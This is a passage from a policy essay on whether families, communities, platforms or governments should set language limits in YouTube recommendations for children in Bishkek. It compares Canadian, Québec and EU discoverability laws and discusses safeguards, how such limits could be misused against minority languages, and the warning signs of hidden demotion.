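Finding other harms requires interviews. Children in the fieldwork said they were ashamed of how they spoke Kyrgyz. Kyrgyz videos at their level might ease this shame, but a page of videos they can't follow could make it worse. A child in a Russian-language class may also need Russian videos for schoolwork, and a family that speaks Uzbek at home could find that Kyrgyz videos have displaced Uzbek ones.

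Kyrgyz creators could lose exposure as well. About 119 of the Russian-language videos in the audit featured ethnically Kyrgyz people. A ceiling on Russian-language videos would reduce their exposure along with that of *Masha and the Bear*, so the trial should track their view counts.

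## Who may set a language limit, and how it can be misused

A family can ask for more Kyrgyz on its own television without anyone's permission, but a rule for every child in Bishkek would also change what children see in families that never asked for it. People disagree about whether anyone should steer the language of recommendations that broadly, and about who would have the right to.

### The arguments on each side

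Supporters of a rule point out that rankings already steer viewers. Escher and colleagues describe a private company that decides what is relevant for users worldwide and tunes its system for profit. Ferraro and colleagues argue that recommendations gradually shape the tastes of whole populations, while users have little say in how companies use their data. On this view, a platform that does nothing about language still affects which languages people hear. YouTube has said that its responsibility to society can override signals such as clicks and watch time.

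Opponents can reply that responding to each viewer is different from deciding the result in advance, because recommendations can change when a viewer switches to Kyrgyz. This is a good reply for adults but much weaker for children, because in the audit, recommendations shifted away from Kyrgyz after programs watched Kyrgyz children's videos.

Children also choose less freely than adults do. In the Bishkek fieldwork, toddlers who couldn't yet speak helped to pick videos by pointing at thumbnails, and it would be strange to treat that as a considered preference for Russian. But some children in the same families were teenagers. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child supports arguments on both sides. Article 13 gives children the freedom to seek and receive information of all kinds. Under Article 17, governments should encourage the media to pay particular regard to the linguistic needs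 of children who are indigenous or belong to a minority. Kyrgyz children in Bishkek are indigenous and native Russian speakers are a minority, so both groups can rely on Article 17.

The best argument for a rule covering more than one family is that a language is useful only if other people speak it. Many adults in Bishkek think Russian is essential for getting ahead, and people who speak only Kyrgyz are stereotyped as backward and rural. Each family may therefore have a good reason to favour Russian, even if nearly all would regret a city where children no longer speak Kyrgyz. One woman told the researchers about a neighbour whose children had all moved to the United States. When he died, they didn't read the Quran at his grave and couldn't properly divide the horse at the funeral dinner. A setting on one family's television does little to keep a child speaking Kyrgyz if the child's friends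 all speak Russian.

However, the community does not have a single view. Escher and colleagues note that Central Asians view Russia more favourably than the United States or China, and that calling Russian rule colonial is controversial even in universities. Parents who speak Russian to their children may have thought carefully about that choice, and can reasonably ask why their neighbours' regret should determine what their own child sees.

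Russian also gives a child access to far more material, including help with schoolwork and hobbies that few Kyrgyz channels cover. Supporters can answer that a minimum number of Kyrgyz videos doesn't affect the other places on the page or search. That answer works for a modest minimum, but not for a cap on Russian videos or a filter that hides them.

The hardest objection concerns the 23.2% of people in Bishkek whose native language is Russian. A citywide minimum for Kyrgyz would take recommendations away from their children's own language, and a cap on Russian would treat that language as a problem. Russia's past power over Kyrgyzstan doesn't give a Russian-speaking six-year-old in Bishkek any power. Supporters' best reply is to offer everyone the same setting, so that a Russian-speaking family in a Kyrgyz-speaking village could ask for more Russian. This answers the objection, but it means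 giving up the citywide rule.

Together, these arguments strongly support asking every family which languages it wants, but only weakly support overriding the answer. The collective argument could justify more than that if recommendations were shown to change which language children speak, but nobody has shown this so far.

### Laws that promote content

Lawmakers in Canada and Europe have already decided some of these questions, though mostly for films, television and music. None of the laws in this table requires a platform to push a language down:

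| Law | What it favours | Does it cover ordinary YouTube uploads? | Does it require demotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Broadcasting Act | Canadian programmes in English, French and Indigenous languages | Mostly not | No |
| Québec's discoverability Act | Original French-language cultural content from anywhere | It can, unless regulations exempt them | No |
| EU Audiovisual Media Services Directive | European works in any language | No | No |
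| EU Digital Services Act | No particular content | Yes | No |

Canada's *Broadcasting Act* (1991), which Parliament extended to streaming services in 2023, requires these services to "clearly promote and recommend" Canadian programmes. The regulator, the CRTC, can set conditions for how a service presents programmes. It could ask a service to show more French-language programmes, for example, but it can't require a specific algorithm such as DetGreedy.

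The Act excludes most videos that people upload to social media. The CRTC can include some by regulation, after considering whether a video earns money, whether a broadcaster has also shown it and whether it has a standard international identifier. It can't include a video that earns nothing for either the uploader or the copyright owner, so the law wouldn't help a grandmother who posts her stories in Cree without earning money from them.

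In May 2026, after receiving 135 written submissions and holding three weeks of hearings, the CRTC (2026) published a framework for discoverability, which it defines as making content available and visible to people, including those who aren't looking for it. It decided that industry-wide targets would be premature, because there is no widely accepted way to measure discoverability and services don't all use the same definition of a Canadian programme. Each service will instead have to measure what it does now and make its own commitments. The CRTC expects to review the results after three years of reporting. As an example of a useful commitment, it suggests letting people filter their recommendations for French, and Escher and colleagues want the same option for Kyrgyz.

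*CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that these rules played a role in ending trade talks with the United States. Prime Minister Mark Carney said American demands would have affected Canada's ability to protect its culture, including French. The CRTC said in August that it would go ahead with the rules anyway, but it was still working out the dates of its proceedings, as L'Écho de Laval reported in *Diffusion en continu* (2026).

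Québec went further in December 2025, when its legislature unanimously passed a law that allows minimum amounts of French-language content to be set, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). The culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, had argued that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes."

*An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025) adds a right to discover and access original French-language cultural content to the province's human rights charter. Its preamble links young people's viewing to their development and their attachment to Québec. The government can set the quantity or proportion of French-language content by regulation, and can set duties for recommending, promoting and displaying it. The government can also treat works made in French separately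 from works that merely have a French version, a distinction that would be useful for Kyrgyz dubs.

The Act contains no percentage, and the government decides when it takes effect. During the 2026 election campaign, the Parti Québécois proposed requiring 30% French-language content on large platforms, as Plante (2026) reported in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*. The effect would depend on whether the 30% applies to a platform's catalogue or to its recommendations.

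Unlike the federal law, Québec's could apply to YouTube's ordinary videos. Mondaq's *Québec introduces Bill 109 on discoverability of French language content* notes that the original bill did not exclude user-generated content, and neither does the final Act. The Act exempts platforms that mainly offer content for Indigenous communities, but that wouldn't help Cree videos on YouTube, which could lose places to French ones.

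In the EU, Article 13 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires on-demand services such as Netflix to have at least 30% European works in their catalogues and to give those works prominence. Services with a small audience or turnover are exempt. Works qualify by where they come from, so an Irish film in English counts as much as one in Irish. Member states can add language rules. France, for example, requires 40% of works in these catalogues to be originally in French. Article 13 doesn't cover YouTube when it hosts other people's videos. The European Commission must evaluate the directive's effects by 19 December 2026.

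The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act regulates recommendations without favouring any content. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and any ways users can change them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, including YouTube, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. The Act doesn't apply in Kyrgyzstan, but the audit there gives a rough idea of what such a version might do. New users with no history saw Russian and Kyrgyz videos about equally often, whereas real children watched almost entirely in Russian. Turning off profiling might help some Kyrgyz families, but it wouldn't give them control over the mix of languages.

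### Who loses when a law promotes something

A duty to promote one language can still reduce the exposure of other content, because a page has a fixed number of places. A maximum for Russian videos always takes places from Russian videos, while a minimum for Kyrgyz videos takes them from whichever videos have the lowest scores, which may be in English.

A service can meet a quota for its catalogue by adding titles, which makes this kind of rule look gentler, but also by removing them. Suppose 2,000 of a service's 12,000 works are European, or 17%. It could reach 30% by adding about 2,300 European works or by removing about 5,300 of the others. Removing works would leave viewers with less to watch and no new European works. A regulator that wants more local content should therefore track the number of titles as well as the percentage.

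The Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating demotion. If a platform demotes a video for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader a statement of reasons, and the uploader can complain. But a language ceiling would lower the rank of videos that have broken no rule, so this protection might not apply. A platform that introduces a ceiling should notify the affected creators anyway, since they could lose much of their audience without knowing why.

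### Four possible deciders

Families, communities, platforms and governments could each decide how much of a language to show. They would need different safeguards:

| Decider | Consent | Notice | Appeal | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User or parent | The person chooses, and older children have a say | The page shows when the setting is on | Anyone in the family can ask to change it | Researchers test whether the setting works as described |
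| Community | Each family can accept or decline the community's choice | The panel publishes its members, advice and reasons | Someone outside the panel hears complaints | A survey covers families who took no part |
| Platform | Families opt in, or answer a question at setup | The company publishes its targets and tells affected creators | A person reviews complaints, then an independent body | Auditors and researchers get data every year |
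| State | The legislature debates the rule, and households can opt out | The government publishes targets and any private agreements | Viewers and creators can go to court, as well as companies | A regulator independent of ministers publishes its findings |

Parents have the strongest claim to set a language limit for young children, since they already decide what a toddler eats, wears and watches. Their claim weakens as the child grows up. A platform could ask children above a certain age, perhaps 13, to agree to the limit and let them see what it changes. Where parents work abroad, the grandparent or aunt raising the child should also be able to set it.

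A community can speak about shared interests that no single family can protect, but someone has to decide who represents it. About 66% of Bishkek's residents are ethnically Kyrgyz, so a simple majority vote could always go against native Russian speakers. The editors Ferraro and colleagues describe would answer to people with knowledge of a culture, who may care about a language much more than the average parent does. Escher and colleagues want platforms to consult Indigenous communities and prioritise the changes those communities ask for, and also warn against assuming that one community's concerns apply to another.

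The Government of Canada's Act contains a useful model for consultation. Before making a decision that could harm an official-language minority, the CRTC must present proposals that aren't final, share the relevant information, be prepared to change its plans and report back to the community. These minorities include English speakers in Québec, whose position is a little like that of Russian speakers in Bishkek. Both groups speak a language that is powerful across the region but are outnumbered where they live. A Kyrgyz panel could follow the same steps with Russian- and Uzbek-speaking families.

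A platform could act faster than anyone else, and only the platform can see whether a change works. But nobody elected it, and it has little commercial reason to care about a small country. Escher and colleagues expect YouTube to be slow to act because technology companies concentrate their spending on Western markets. Companies may also adapt to the governments of larger countries. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that Google Maps draws a line between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine for users in Russia but not for users elsewhere.

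A government can force a company to act, and a democratic one can claim to represent everyone. Kyrgyzstan might struggle to do this, since Canada, a much larger market, came under American pressure when it tried. Russia could also retaliate. Escher and colleagues describe it suspending imports over language policies it considered anti-Russian. Even a small state with too little power over YouTube may have a great deal of power over its own citizens.

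Québec's Act shows how a democratic law can leave gaps in the safeguards. It lets a company challenge its registration or a penalty before a tribunal, but it creates no similar appeal for a viewer or creator who objects to how a platform applies the rules. The minister chooses the public servants who check compliance. The public has no right to see platforms' reports on how visible French-language content is. Nobody can seek judicial review of what the minister or those officials do in their official functions, except on questions of jurisdiction.

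The Act also has some good safeguards. The minister must publish a report at least every three years. If a platform negotiates duties that differ from the usual ones, a public register must list them, and the agreement can last no more than four years. The federal system still has stronger outside checks, because the CRTC is a separate regulator that must publish its proposed orders and let interested people comment.

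### Using the same control against a language

Governments and platforms have often restricted the smaller language, and a rule that looks neutral on paper can still be aimed at one group. A Turkish law in force from 1983 to 1991 banned publishing in any language that was not the first official language of a country Turkey recognised. The ban covered Kurdish, although the law did not mention it.

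More recent cases come from Chinese platforms. In 2020 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had cut off livestreams by people speaking Cantonese. The company said it was still developing its ability to moderate the language. Even if that was the reason, the speakers lost their audience. The same year, Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had shut down Bainu, a Mongolian-language social network, as parents in Inner Mongolia protested against replacing Mongolian with Mandarin in schools. In 2021 the technology site Protocol reported that the language-learning app Talkmate had removed its Tibetan and Uyghur courses, citing government policy, and that users of the video site Bilibili could no longer comment in either language.

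These were bans and removals, which users notice quickly. A lower position in the recommendations is much harder to notice, because the videos stay online and users can still find them by searching. Escher and colleagues mention one case of this kind, involving political content rather than language, in which the Russian search engine Yandex suppressed results that described Soviet-era famines as genocides.

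A platform that can identify Kyrgyz, Uyghur or Tibetan videos to promote them can also use that ability to hide them. This is a good reason to store language preferences as each family's own choice rather than as a central list of favoured and disfavoured languages. A new government could quickly reverse a central list, but it would have to override families openly to reverse their choices.

### Warning signs

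The clearest warning sign is a target that the platform or government won't publish. Outsiders can then detect a demotion only by measuring it, which takes a lot of data when a language is rare. Suppose the share of recommendations in Kyrgyz fell from 2% to 1%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for live tests, an auditor would need about 2,400 recommendations from before the change and as many from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The auditor could need twice as many if videos on the same page tend to be alike. The homepage test in Kyrgyzstan collected about 1,400 in each place. Repeating the same test regularly would be more useful than one large audit, because it would record what was normal before anyone made a change.

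Inferring ethnicity is another bad sign, even if the stated aim is to help. A platform doesn't need to know that a child is Kyrgyz to honour a request for Kyrgyz videos, and once it has made a list of people by ethnicity, someone else can ask for the list. Language preferences can hint at ethnicity too, so the platform should use them only for recommendations and delete them when the family leaves. Similarly, Canada's federal Act lets the CRTC require figures about audiences, but not information that could identify an individual viewer.

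People should also be able to turn off a language limit. It should stay off after updates, and turning it off should not remove parental controls that the family wants to keep. The number of people who opt out is useful evidence of whether a default suits them. If half of Russian-speaking families turn off a default, it is wrong for them, and the platform should ask before applying it to anyone else.

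Political content needs the most care. A limit on Russian-language videos for children might begin with cartoons, but if it covered everything in Russian, it would also limit news, including reporting by Russians who oppose their government. A Kyrgyz quota could also do harm if officials decided which Kyrgyz channels counted. In October 2022 Kyrgyzstan blocked the website of Azattyk, the Kyrgyz-language service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, over a video about fighting on the border with Tajikistan. A government could promote Kyrgyz and still leave such an outlet off its list.

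The rule should therefore cover only children's entertainment and education, not news or search. People outside the government should decide which channels qualify, using published criteria that a rejected channel can challenge. An expiry date would also help, because the government or platform would then have to justify renewing the rule with evidence of its effects.
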